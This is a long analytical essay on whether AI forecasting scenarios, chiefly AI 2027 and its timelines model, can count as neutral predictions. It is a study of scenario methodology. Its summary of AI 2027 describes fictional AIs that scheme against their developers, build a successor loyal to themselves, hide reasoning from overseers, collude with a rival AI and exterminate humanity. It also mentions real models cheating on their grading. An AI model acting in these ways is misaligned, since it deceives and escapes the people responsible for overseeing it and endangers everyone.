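# Can Scenarios About the Future of AI Be Neutral Predictions?

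## What an AI scenario is and what it would mean for one to be neutral

An AI scenario is a connected account, told in steps and usually with dates, of how artificial intelligence might develop and what would follow. The best-known examples come from the AI Futures Project, a small research nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the story of a race to build superhuman AI. *AI 2027* says that it is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is "predictive accuracy". In July 2026 the group published another long story, *AI 2040*, which its launch post called "a recommendation, not a prediction".

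Four people worked on both documents, and both are long, detailed narratives that give dates for events. So, by the team's own account, the difference between predicting and recommending lies in what the authors intended. Critics doubt that the team could ever have accurately called the 2025 document a prediction. They argue that a story about the future has to start from premises, and that those premises reflect the author's politics and philosophy. To judge that objection, we need to know what kinds of scenario there are and what "neutral" could mean for each.

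Four technical terms come up in nearly every AI scenario. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far above it, and estimates of its length range from minutes to centuries. Misaligned AI is AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

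The choice of definition can move a date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models mostly drafted and researchers checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of the 69-year gap reflects the time that firms would need to put the machines to work, but the two descriptions sound similar enough that a reader could easily confuse them.

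### Predictive, exploratory and prescriptive scenarios

Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007), in *The current state of scenario development*, counted 23 variations of scenario technique in eight categories. Futures researchers usually classify scenarios by the question the user wants answered, as Börjeson and colleagues (2006) did in *Scenario types and techniques*. A predictive scenario answers "what will happen?", an exploratory one "what can happen?", and a normative one "how can a specific target be reached?" Writers on AI tend to call the normative kind prescriptive. For example, Larsen (2026), who co-wrote AI 2040, asks in a follow-up, *Plan A*, for many competing scenarios, "some predictive, and some prescriptive".

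*Anticipatory Ethics and the Role of Uncertainty* (2020) distinguishes predictive scenarios, which attach probabilities to outcomes, from exploratory scenarios, in which outcomes need only be plausible.

Predictive scenarios fit awkwardly into this scheme. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (2008) quotes Herman Kahn, the American strategist who did much to develop the method, as insisting that "the scenario is not used as a predictive device". Börjeson and colleagues concede that Kahn would have rejected their broader use of the word, but they kept it because many practitioners talk that way. By Kahn's standard, a "scenario forecast", which is what the AI 2027 team calls its work, is close to a contradiction in terms. Kahn was answering the complaint that scenarios lose touch with reality. A scenario that predicts nothing cannot predict wrongly, and even an unrealistic one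 may help a discussion. An author who claims predictive accuracy gives up that defence. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept this because they want people to be able to check years later who was right.

One document can also combine more than one kind of scenario. PBL's *Using scenarios for environmental, nature and spatial planning policy* (2019), a guide from a Dutch government agency, defines scenarios broadly enough to include possible futures, desirable ones, or both together. AI 2040 combines them. The AI Futures Project recommends that governments carry out its plan and does not expect them to, but it presents the effects that would follow as predictions. A reader therefore has to ask of each step whether the authors expect it, think it possible or want it, and can easily lose track. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports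 that the group intends such documents as strategic scenarios, not prophecies. That description fits AI 2040 well enough but fits poorly with the stated goal of AI 2027.

A forecast in the narrow sense is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability and a date, such as a 20% chance of AGI by 2030. Sarma and colleagues point out that such a figure is of little use to an official who has to make a decision, because she cannot learn from it whether a treaty or a research programme would move the 20% to 10% or to 30%. A scenario adds an order of events, people who make decisions, and a reason why each step leads to the next. However, nobody can easily score a scenario. The forecast can be scored by checking whether AGI has arrived by 2030, but a story with forty events will probably come true in part, and its author and critics can then argue about which parts mattered.

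### Four tests of neutrality

People who call a scenario neutral, or deny that it is, may have any of four things in mind.

A scenario is neutral in aim if its authors are trying to be accurate rather than to win support for something. Outsiders cannot observe this directly, so they have to go by what the authors say, whether they bet on it, and how they behave when events go against them. An author who recommends a plan can still be neutral in this sense if they try to be honest about what the plan would do. Kokotajlo told the reporter behind Semafor's *View* that the goal of AI 2040 was careful analysis rather than persuasion, although the reporter had described the group as advocating a pause.

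A set of scenarios is neutral in coverage if it matches the range of futures that its authors believe in. Because the standard is their own belief, authors with foolish beliefs can meet it if they show all of them. Publishing several scenarios together does not guarantee neutrality. *European Energy Vision 2060* (2025) describes a common method in energy planning that reduces the future to two key factors, allows each of them two developments, and tells a story for each of the four combinations. The four stories can still agree about everything that the team did not pick as a factor. For example, if the factors are fast or slow takeoff and rivalry or cooperation between states, all four scenarios include a takeoff.

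A scenario can be neutral in its premises even if they are controversial, as long as its authors state the contestable ones, such as which definition of AGI they use, or whether AI can take over AI research without running into a shortage of chips.

A scenario is neutral in effect if it does not push readers towards a policy. This is the hardest test to make precise, because accurate information also moves people. A correct flood forecast makes a town want higher dykes, and nobody faults the forecast for that. The test should therefore be whether the story moves readers further than the same claims would in a plain table, which experiments could measure.

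A scenario can do well on some of these tests and fail others, as an invented case shows. A small institute of forecasters, with no client or cause, spends a year on a scenario, and its members bet their own money on the dates. They publish a single story in which AI systems take control from humans in 2033, with an annex that lists forty assumptions. The scenario does well on aim and premises. But it fails on coverage, because the members give a takeover only a one-in-five chance and show no other outcome. If people who read the story come away wanting a moratorium on AI research, while people who read only the annex do not, the scenario also fails on effect, even though nobody at the institute has lied or hidden an assumption.

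### The arithmetic of long stories

The length of a scenario has a cost that a small calculation makes plain. The numbers are an illustration and describe no actual document. Take a story with ten branch points, that is, moments at which events could go more than one way. At each of them, given that everything earlier in the story has happened, events go the story's way with probability 0.8. The probability of the whole story is the product of the ten:

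0.8 × 0.8 × … × 0.8 = 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107, or about 11%.

The story is very probably false even though every step is likely. If each of the ten steps has a probability of 0.9, the whole story has a probability of 35%, and each step would need about 0.93 for the story to reach even odds. Each of these probabilities is conditional on everything earlier having happened. This matters because events in a good scenario support one another, so a step that looks improbable from today may be likely once the earlier ones have occurred. A critic who multiplies the odds of each step as seen from today can therefore get far too low a figure.

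Sarma and colleagues report a standing disagreement about detailed scenarios. Defenders argue that the detail forces critics to name the step they find implausible. Sceptics answer that plausible steps can combine into an implausible whole. Arithmetic supports the sceptics on the narrow question of whether the full story will happen, because the probabilities of the steps multiply and the product can be small even when no single step is implausible.

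The 11% is the probability of this exact path. The ending may be more likely, because other paths may also lead to it. The published story may still be the most likely single path. If each branch point has two options and the story's option always has a probability of 0.8, a path that departs from the story exactly once has a probability of 0.2 × 0.8⁹, or about 2.7%, which makes the published story four times as likely. Kokotajlo and colleagues draw a related distinction about dates. When they published, 2027 was their modal year for AGI, the single most likely one, while their median years, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later.

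In *Superintelligence soon*, a reaction to AI 2040, the economics writer James Pethokoukis (2026) suggests a harsher rule, that one plainly absurd key premise is reason enough to treat a whole scenario as absurd. This is sound for the full sequence of events, which can't be more probable than its least probable event. But it doesn't extend to each part of the scenario, because an absurd assumption about economic growth in 2035 is no reason to reject the predictions for 2028.

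### The arithmetic of omitted futures

Coverage has its own sum, again with invented figures. The institute now adds a second ending, in which a handful of people end up controlling the most powerful AI. Its members' full beliefs, and the share that each future receives if a reader takes the two endings to be the only ones, look like this:

| Future | The authors' belief | Share among the endings on the page |
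|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 20% | 57% |
| Concentration of power | 15% | 43% |
| Slow muddling through | 40% | absent |
| Plateau in AI progress | 25% | absent |

The authors give one ending a 20% chance and the other 15%. A reader who sees only these two alarming futures is left with odds of 57 to 43 between them, without the other 65%, which includes the outcome the authors think likeliest. The reader may not even get those odds, since two endings of equal length with no numbers suggest that they are equally likely.

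The AI Futures Project gives some grounds for this worry, since it now sums up AI 2027 as a prediction that the race would end in "either extinction or irreversible concentration of power". *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), a paper on how organisations talk about AI, criticises such narratives more broadly for presenting the technology's path as predetermined and narrowing policy debate to extreme scenarios. Of the four tests, this criticism concerns coverage and effect, so it could be justified even when an author is sincere and states every premise.

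Leaving out the 65% is justifiable in a document meant for contingency planning. Sarma and colleagues advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, as defence ministries do when they prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. The omission is much harder to justify in a document that readers will take as a forecast, but adding one sentence with the probability that neither ending happens would fix most of the problem.

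### Three claims that critics run together

Objections to AI scenarios often combine three claims that need quite different support: that every scenario has premises, that these premises lean towards what the authors already believed, and that no author can avoid or disclose this.

Every scenario has premises, but this does little to discredit any of them. Weather forecasts also rest on premises, as does a critic's expectation that AI progress will be slow.

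The claim that a scenario's premises lean one way is a claim about the people who wrote it, so it needs evidence about them. Even honest writers would produce some lean, since they write down what they believe. The lean can be called bias if their beliefs came from something other than evidence, or if they would have chosen other premises had these led to an unwelcome conclusion. There is some evidence that who writes a scenario affects its content. Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, had 119 news consumers, content creators and technology developers in the European Union write short stories about harm from generative AI in the news, and the expected harms differed between the groups. However, the instructions also told each group what sort of main character to use, which may account for part of the difference.

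A post on the forum LessWrong, *ai 2027 response followup*, combines a claim about what AI 2027 assumes with a claim about why. Its writer supposes that Kokotajlo wrote AI 2027 to influence AI strategy, and that it treats AI research as a race because he has spent years thinking about how OpenAI could win. Readers can check that the text assumes a race, but tracing that assumption to Kokotajlo's career is conjecture, and would not show that there is no race.

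*Scenarios in Computing Research*, a review of 59 papers by Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), states that scenarios are not neutral. It quotes the futures scholar Cynthia Selin, who calls them "always selective and political" even when the people writing them aim for objectivity. Scenarios are clearly selective, because nobody can write down every future. Calling them political needs a further argument, because an author who picks the path she honestly thinks most likely has made a selection without necessarily taking a side.

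The institute can disclose its missing 65%, but not a premise that none of its members has noticed. People who have worked together for years probably share a few such premises. Outsiders may be better placed to find them, and Kokotajlo and colleagues gave them an incentive to look by announcing thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

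## AI 2027: how its premises and endings were chosen

AI 2027 is a good scenario to examine for premises that a team shares without noticing, because its authors published an account of how they worked and arguments for many of their assumptions.

### The story up to the vote

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, from mid-2025 to October 2027. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research, and each of its models, named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on, helps to build the next. China is behind, so its government pools the country's researchers around one company, DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which programs better than any human, and by September it has Agent-4, which is also better than any human at AI research. Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training rewarded success at tasks and the appearance of honesty,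 and it starts designing a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. OpenBrain's safety team finds signs of this but no proof, and a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. In response, the White House sets up a committee of officials and company leaders. The story splits into different endings after the safety researchers ask the committee to stop using Agent-4 and other staff answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind.

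In the "race" ending of Kokotajlo and colleagues' "AI 2027", the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-5 wins the government's trust and secretly makes a deal with the Chinese AI, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds a superintelligence that the committee controls.

### How the team wrote it

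Kokotajlo and colleagues say they wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then asked what would happen next, and repeated this until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again, many times according to the preface of the PDF edition. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, which are role-playing games about a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. They say they "weren't trying to reach any particular ending". The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the result in a livelier style. The team invited critics to get in touch, in addition to planning the prizes for rival scenarios.

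There is no particular reason to doubt this account, though it is the authors' own. The exercises and comments probably caught many errors, but an exercise tests what people do from a given starting position and cannot show that the position is right.

The statement about not aiming at an ending applies only to the race ending. The team wrote the slowdown ending later to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises. In *Footnotes*, the notes to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that this was harder because they "were trying to get it to reach a good outcome" from a difficult position. So only the race ending came from asking what would happen, and the slowdown is closer to a prescriptive scenario. The website presents both under the same stated goal of predictive accuracy. The team seems to have seen the problem, since they attached a note headed "The slowdown ending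 is not a recommendation", but a reader could still think the two endings are equally good guesses.

The date was also kept partly for convenience. In *Introducing AI 2027*, his announcement of the project, Alexander reports that Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase of AI progress moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were working. They stayed with 2027 because it was still his modal year, and also "because it would be annoying to change". Once a plot is finished, the work of rewriting it gives its writers a reason to keep a premise that is unrelated to the evidence.

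Some readers who take AI 2027 seriously complain that its course is too smooth. This follows from the method of asking at every stage what will probably happen next. Suppose that ten disruptions could hit AI development in the next few years, such as a war over Taiwan or a financial crash, and that each has an independent 10% chance. A writer using this method would reasonably leave out each one, but the chance that none of them happens is only 35%. Since most such disruptions would cause delay, a story written this way will tend to run faster than real events. AI 2027 does include shocks, including a theft and a leak, but they arise from the AI race itself and mostly add to the drama.

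The authors can answer that any particular disruption would have made the story less probable. They can also point out that they disclosed the gap between their modal and median years from the start, in the first footnote. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, they added a notice to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings".

### Five premises and the arguments for them

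AI 2027 depends mainly on five premises: AI automates AI research, one American company leads, a Chinese rival is close behind, AI trained by present methods ends up misaligned, and everyone else's defences are too weak to matter. It argues for these premises in footnotes, research supplements and fold-out boxes on the web page, but gives much more argument for some than for others.

**Automated AI research.** This premise has by far the fullest defence. AI 2027 uses a progress multiplier to describe how much AI speeds up research. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in three weeks without AI. In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. These figures allow for bottlenecks, such as the computing power that experiments need. In March 2027, OpenBrain has the equivalent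 of 50,000 copies of the best human programmer, each working at thirty times human speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast as they would without AI.

One of the boxes in AI 2027 shows how years of research shrink to months. The team estimates that humans alone would need about 3.5 years to get from a superhuman programmer to a superhuman AI researcher. They then assume that AI multiplies the speed of research by 5 at the start of that period, rising exponentially to 25 by the end. The average speed-up is about ten, so 42 months become roughly four. A critic can dispute the 3.5 years or the starting value of 5, and the team deserves credit for publishing both numbers. They add that the changes of 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times slower or faster. They calculated separately when the superhuman programmer would arrive, and have since revised that forecast.

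The main text of AI 2027 gives almost no argument for its premise that one American company is ahead of the rest. It names the company OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real firm and assumes that the others are "3–9 months behind", but the reason for the name doesn't justify the size of the lead. The lead matters a great deal because it lets ten people in one committee decide for the whole country. If two competitors had been only a month behind, a vote to stop would have handed the lead to one of them.

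The team later came to doubt the premise. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) notes that several companies seemed to be competing for first place at the start of 2026, and tells a new story in which two American rivals trail OpenBrain by one month. Honest forecasters ought to revise their premises like this, but the revision also means that the 2025 scenario had dealt with an open question with large consequences in a parenthesis.

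AI 2027 assumes a close Chinese rival, and it treats the technical side of this premise carefully but says little about the politics. The footnotes estimate how many chips China will smuggle, import and make for itself, and they compare the release dates of real Chinese and American models. A long box explains how spies could copy Agent-2 in under two hours, including how fast the files leave the building. The story gives only a few lines to an arms-control treaty. Diplomats consider one, American officials prefer to increase their lead, and Chinese overtures "lead nowhere". In the race ending, China offers large concessions for a pause, and the President turns them down after OpenBrain's leaders ask why they should stop when they are winning.

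That may be a fair guess about American politics, but the ending depends on it. The committee's main reason for keeping Agent-4 running is that DeepCent is only two months behind. A reader who thinks Washington would take the deal can accept every technical number in the document and still expect a different ending.

AI 2027 argues at length, though with heavy hedging, that AI will be misaligned by default. In its account, trainers can reward answers that look honest, but outside a few checkable fields they can't tell whether those answers are honest. Further training on difficult tasks then distorts whatever good character the AI started with. AI 2027 cites experiments on real models, including one in which OpenAI's models cheated on their grading and wrote in their working notes that they would do so. It also says that there is no consensus about what goals advanced AI would have, that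 the format required choosing one specific hypothesis, and that Agent-3 might well care about people to some extent.

The premise depends on a second one, that humans can no longer read the models' reasoning. From the spring of 2027, OpenBrain's models think in "neuralese", passing long strings of numbers back to themselves instead of written words. AI 2027 concedes that if AIs went on reasoning in mostly faithful English, misalignment would be much easier to spot and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

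AI 2027 assumes that defences outside the leading AI project stay weak, a premise readers could easily miss. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that the scenario implicitly lets the leading AI acquire godlike powers while everyone else's capabilities stay roughly where they are. This conflicts with the scenario's own graphics, which show cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. A world that can do that, he says, should be able to fit its buildings with air filters and virus sensors.

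He roughly estimates how much defences could slow the spread of the biological weapons in the final attack. Better air quality might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together, these would reduce the spread by a factor of about 18, which he thinks would stop even measles. He makes similar arguments about hacking, where developers with strong AI could find the holes in their software before releasing it, and about manipulation, where people could have their own AI to warn them. He claims only that a substantial chance of partial failure might deter an AI that already holds a comfortable position from attacking, not that humans would win.

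AI 2027 suggests a reply to Buterin. He grants that his defences need local authorities who are not the AI's puppets, systems that it cannot hack all at once, and a public that still wants to protect itself. By 2029 in the race ending, the American and Chinese AIs have merged into one system, which controls the political institutions and which most people trust. So the underlying disagreement is about whether any independent AI of comparable strength would still exist by then, which goes back to the premise of a single leader. Buterin's objection is strong here, because the scenario gives OpenBrain 20% of the world's AI computing power in August 2027 and all American companies together 70%. Other American companies therefore had half of the world's total, yet their AIs have little part in what follows.

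Buterin's argument also shows how a premise that looks purely technical can imply a policy. If nobody can defend against the leading AI, the only option is to make sure it is a good one, and a well-meaning person might join the front-runner to help it win. If defences can keep up, spreading AI capabilities widely is safer, and trying to beat China no matter what becomes dangerous in itself. Buterin and the AI 2027 team both want to slow down superintelligence, but they disagree about how to use the extra time.

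A harsher explanation for the premises is commercial, and it can be made from the text alone, without conjecture about Kokotajlo's career. AI 2027 assumes that AI will soon automate its own improvement, that computing power decides who wins, that one company is ahead, and that the government needs that company to beat China. These premises would be worth a fortune to OpenAI if investors believed them. In the slowdown ending, the President even uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of five trailing American companies and have most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain.

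Kokotajlo and Lifland write that they have "no desire to hype AI", and Kokotajlo left OpenAI over concerns about safety. AI 2027 also portrays its fictional AI company, OpenBrain, unfavorably. OpenBrain's managers ignore many warnings, and in one ending its AI exterminates humanity. More importantly, a claim can be true even if it suits a company. For example, a chip shortage can be real even though it benefits chipmakers.

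The weaker version of the objection still holds. The team lists experience at OpenAI among its sources, and people who have worked at a company may still share its view of what matters, even after they have quarrelled with it about safety. The emphasis on computing power could come from their time there. Whether it is a mistake depends on how much computing power determines the outcome.

### The futures that two endings leave out

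The race and slowdown endings have the same history up to October 2027 and separate over one decision. They therefore cover uncertainty about what the committee will do and very little of the uncertainty about the two years before it. The authors themselves took several other futures seriously:

| Future missing from both endings | What the authors wrote about it |
|---|---|
| Superhuman programming arrives later | Their own medians ran from 2028 to 2030 |
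| Nobody catches Agent-4 scheming | They thought this "very plausible" |
| AIs go on reasoning in readable English | They thought this possible, and more hopeful |
| Several American companies stay level | They gave it a scenario of its own in 2026 |

AI 2027 also has no ending in which AI progress stalls, a treaty stops the race before somebody builds superintelligence, or power ends up widely spread. In the slowdown ending, the committee holds the power and happens to use it well. A summary on the AI 2027 website introduces this good conduct with the word "thankfully", which is fitting because nothing in the arrangement guarantees it. A committee that used its power badly would be a third ending, with the same technology and the same vote.

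AI 2027 describes itself as depicting one of many possible futures. It doesn't estimate the probability of outcomes other than its two endings, though it does estimate details as specific as the number of smuggled chips.

The team's description of the slowdown ending has become less hopeful. In 2025 the team called it the "more hopeful" ending. The group's 2026 summary of AI 2027 mentions only extinction and irreversible concentration of power. If extinction is the race ending, then irreversible concentration of power must be the hopeful one. Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* similarly gives "permanent techno-oligarchy" as the alternative to the end of the world. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing a podcast about AI 2040, also state as fact that AI 2027 ended in these two ways.

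It would be unfair to call this a reversal, because Alexander's 2025 announcement already said that if alignment succeeds, power passes by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the executive branch, and that the result could fairly be called "technofeudalism". The website's summary of the slowdown stated just as plainly who would control humanity's fate. But "irreversible" is much darker than either account, since the announcement also said that this group would be too divided to be crushingly dictatorial, and in the summary the committee releases its AI to the public and brings about rapid growth.

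The authors may have become more pessimistic, or they may have stressed the worst feature of the old ending because a recommended plan looks better beside two disasters. We can't tell which from the wording alone. Some early readers understood that ending very differently. Buterin, who read the scenario closely enough to dissect its final attack, described its two outcomes as annihilation and, from an American perspective, utopia. If the slowdown was always meant as a warning about oligarchy, he missed it. By the authors' 2026 description, AI 2027 contained no acceptable future, which is a serious gap in coverage for a team that later wrote "what they think should happen instead".

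### Storytelling and influence

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims that AGI is near, argues in *The “AI 2027” Scenario* that the scenario persuades readers through its narrative technique, not the strength of its forecasting. He complains that whenever the story needs a much better AI, the authors say little about how it was built and cut to a briefing for the President. He also thinks that the prose starts out neutral and turns emotional, and that the charts make largely invented numbers look scientific.

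Marcus is right that the White House scenes make Agent-3 feel real without giving any reason to expect it. But he goes too far when he says that AI 2027 offers no causal mechanism. He dismisses neuralese as science-fiction jargon, although one of the scenario's boxes explains it, cites a 2024 Meta paper that tried the idea, and gives a reason why the leading companies had not yet adopted it. Neuralese may not work on schedule, but it is an ordinary research proposal. The training method he mocks in the same passage is close to the one behind AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go.

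Alexander answers in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the research supplements turn a "cool story" into a serious contribution to debate, but he adds that many people seem to have missed them. That rather helps Marcus's case. The supplements can justify the authors' beliefs, but they can't have persuaded people who read only the story.

Marcus also estimates the probability of the dark ending. He takes eight conditions that it needs, gives each a 5% chance, which he calls generous, and assumes that they are independent. The product is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion. The result is so small mainly because of these assumptions. Independence is implausible here, since superhuman programming would make a superhuman AI researcher much more likely. If each condition had a 50% chance once the earlier ones had come true, the result would be 0.4%, and at 80% it would be 17%. Marcus's complaint that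 the authors give no probabilities for alternative scenarios is stronger, since the omission leaves room for estimates as different as these.

Another worry is that the scenario might help bring about what it describes. AI 2027 addresses this in its fourth footnote: "Sometimes people mix prediction and recommendation, hoping to create a self-fulfilling-prophecy effect." The authors add that they "emphatically are not doing this" and hope the events in the story never happen.

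In the footnote, the team denies predicting something because they wanted it. Few people had accused them of that, and nobody supposes they want the race ending. The more serious charge is that a vivid account of a dreaded future can make it look unavoidable and so discourage people from trying to prevent it. Marcus argues along these lines. He accepts that the team wants to slow the race, but he thinks that stories about imminent AGI help the leading companies raise money and that a plot about rivalry with China strengthens the hawks in both countries. The team's good intentions don't answer these criticisms, which are about the document's effects.

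The authors can say that AI 2027 does not present the future as fixed. The fate of the world depends on a committee vote that could have gone the other way, and they published the scenario hoping for a wide conversation about how to steer towards something better. I find this reading about half convincing. The vote does show readers a moment at which people could act. But for more than two years before it, every attempt to slow things down fails, and a reader could reasonably conclude that there is no point in trying until the last minute. Neither Marcus nor the authors measure whether real readers draw that conclusion.

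Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President J. D. Vance read AI 2027. This is evidence of the scenario's political influence but not of bias, since politicians read accurate documents as well as slanted ones. In a 2025 interview, the columnist Ross Douthat asked Vance whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause as well. Supporters of a pause can welcome the fact that he did not rule one out, though people who fear a race can point out that he immediately thought of China. He need not have got that concern from AI 2027, because American officials had been treating new technology as a contest with China for years before the scenario appeared.

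## The timelines model behind AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario depends on an AI that programs better than any human by March 2027, and the team supported that date with a mathematical model. A model has an advantage over a story because anyone can rerun it with different numbers. But it also rests on assumptions, as a plot does, and they can be harder to notice. In this model, an assumption about the shape of a curve affects the result more than some of the measurements do.

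### How the model extends a trend

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when the first "superhuman coder" will arrive. This is an AI that does the coding work of AI research thirty times faster than a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run thirty copies of it per human engineer on 5% of its computing power. The paper's simpler method extends a trend that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had reported shortly before.

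METR measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. Task length is how long skilled humans take to do the task. An AI with an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take skilled humans 15 minutes. METR found that time horizons had been doubling at a fairly regular pace since 2019.

To turn this trend into a date, Lifland and Jurkovic started from a horizon of 15 minutes, the result for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They also needed the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder, and their choices differed by a factor of 80. Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work, or 250 hours. Lifland thought six months would be enough if measured by how long the best engineers take on real projects, but he chose ten years, or 20,000 working hours, for METR's easier measure.

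The next input is the doubling time. METR's data gave 7 months since 2019 and 3.5 months since 2024, though the second figure came from only a few models. Lifland and Jurkovic chose 4.5 months, based on their judgement of how much weight to give the recent models.

Finally, they had to decide whether each doubling would take as long as the one before. Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time, 45% to each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% to each taking 10% more. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy of the supplement without the later edits, has the same numbers, so the team did not change them after the criticism began.

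The model then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one because companies have better models in-house than the ones they sell. It also speeds everything up because AI helps AI researchers. A computer runs the calculation thousands of times, drawing most of the inputs from wide ranges, so the result is a spread of dates.

### What a 10% reduction does

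Let n be the number of doublings needed. The time to reach the threshold, before any help from AI, is:

Constant doublings: 4.5 × n months

Shrinking doublings: 4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The second formula never gives more than 45 months, however large n gets. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, so an AI on this curve that starts in March 2025 has an infinite time horizon by December 2028. The table compares the two curves, first from a round starting point of one hour and then from the supplement's 15 minutes.

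| Start | Target | Constant doublings | Shrinking doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 167 hours (one work-month) | 33 months | 24 months |
| 1 hour | 20,000 hours | 64 months | 35 months |
| 15 minutes | 250 hours (Jurkovic's threshold) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 15 minutes | 20,000 hours (Lifland's threshold) | 73 months | 37 months |

If every doubling of the time horizon takes the same amount of time, the model reaches Jurkovic's and Lifland's thresholds 28 months apart. If each doubling is faster than the last, the gap is less than eight months, because by the time the horizon is that long, each further doubling takes only a few weeks. Assuming faster doublings therefore makes the forecast depend much less on how good a superhuman coder has to be.

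*Beyond The Last Horizon*, an AI Futures Project blog post about the method, mentions the complaint that the method relies too heavily on extending straight lines on graphs. On METR's graph, a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. The forecast's bend away from that line is more controversial. Lifland has said that without the bend, and with his other choices unchanged, the model still gives a probability of more than 10% that superhuman coders will arrive by the end of 2027.

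The forecast also makes a political assumption, that no government slows AI down and the companies don't slow down voluntarily. Lifland and Jurkovic state this at the top of the page, where it belongs, but a reader who remembers only the date will forget that it depends on this assumption.

Lifland puts more weight on a second method. It starts from the date when AI reaches the practical ceiling on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks, and adds the estimated months needed to close each remaining gap between those tasks and real work. One gap is working without automatic feedback. Jurkovic thought it would take 3 months to close, Lifland 6, and professional forecasters from a company called FutureSearch about 18. Because their estimates differed so much, the same method gave median dates of 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for FutureSearch, and the team published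 all three.

### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The team replied briefly at the time. In December, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025) addressed the objections one by one.

titotal objected above all to the weight on the accelerating curve. The supplement had given two main reasons for it. Recent horizons had doubled faster than earlier ones, and for humans the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one day to two. titotal answered that the recent speed-up could be a one-off gain or a new steady rate, and that AI might find long tasks especially hard because it has fewer examples to learn from. They then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable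 numbers. The curves matched the past about equally well, but by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

Lifland and colleagues concede that their thinking about this was underdeveloped when they published, but they now believe they should have given acceleration a probability above 45%. Their main argument is that an AI much better than humans at everything would succeed at any task a human can do, however long it takes the human. By their definition, such an AI has an infinite time horizon, which a curve with a constant doubling time never reaches. They add that long tasks rely heavily on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one long task to another.

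The first argument is better than it sounds, because the curve has to bend upward somewhere if such an AI ever arrives. But the forecast depends on the bend coming between task lengths of 15 minutes and ten work-years, and the curve could stay almost straight over that range and rise sharply afterwards. Lifland and colleagues admit this is conceivable, but their best guess is an earlier, more gradual bend. When Lifland estimated how hard successive doublings would be, without looking at what his answers implied for the model, he concluded that the model's curve accelerates too aggressively at short horizons. He expects substantial acceleration to begin somewhere between tasks that take weeks and tasks that take months.

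By the arithmetic above, the shrinking curve always reaches infinity after 45 months, so the starting horizon hardly matters. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need 234 months to reach Lifland's threshold if every doubling took the same time, but only 45 if each doubling took less time than the last. titotal took this as a sign that something was wrong with the curve.

Lifland and colleagues reply that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. They argue that how long a doubling takes depends on how capable the AI already is, so a much weaker AI would also have a much longer first doubling. This seems right, and it answers the nanosecond example. But it makes the forecast depend even more on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, and the rate was close to a guess. If each doubling took 5% less time than the last instead of 10%, going from 15 minutes to 20,000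 hours would take 51 months, not 37. The original model included no uncertainty about this rate. When Lifland added some in May 2025, however, his median moved by only a month.

titotal's most productive objection concerned the help that AI gives to researchers. Lifland assumed that AI made progress in algorithms about 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast once a superhuman coder existed. The model applied this speed-up to every curve, so even the "exponential" one accelerated. When titotal ran the formula backwards, it gave multipliers below 1 for earlier years, as though AI tools had once slowed research down.

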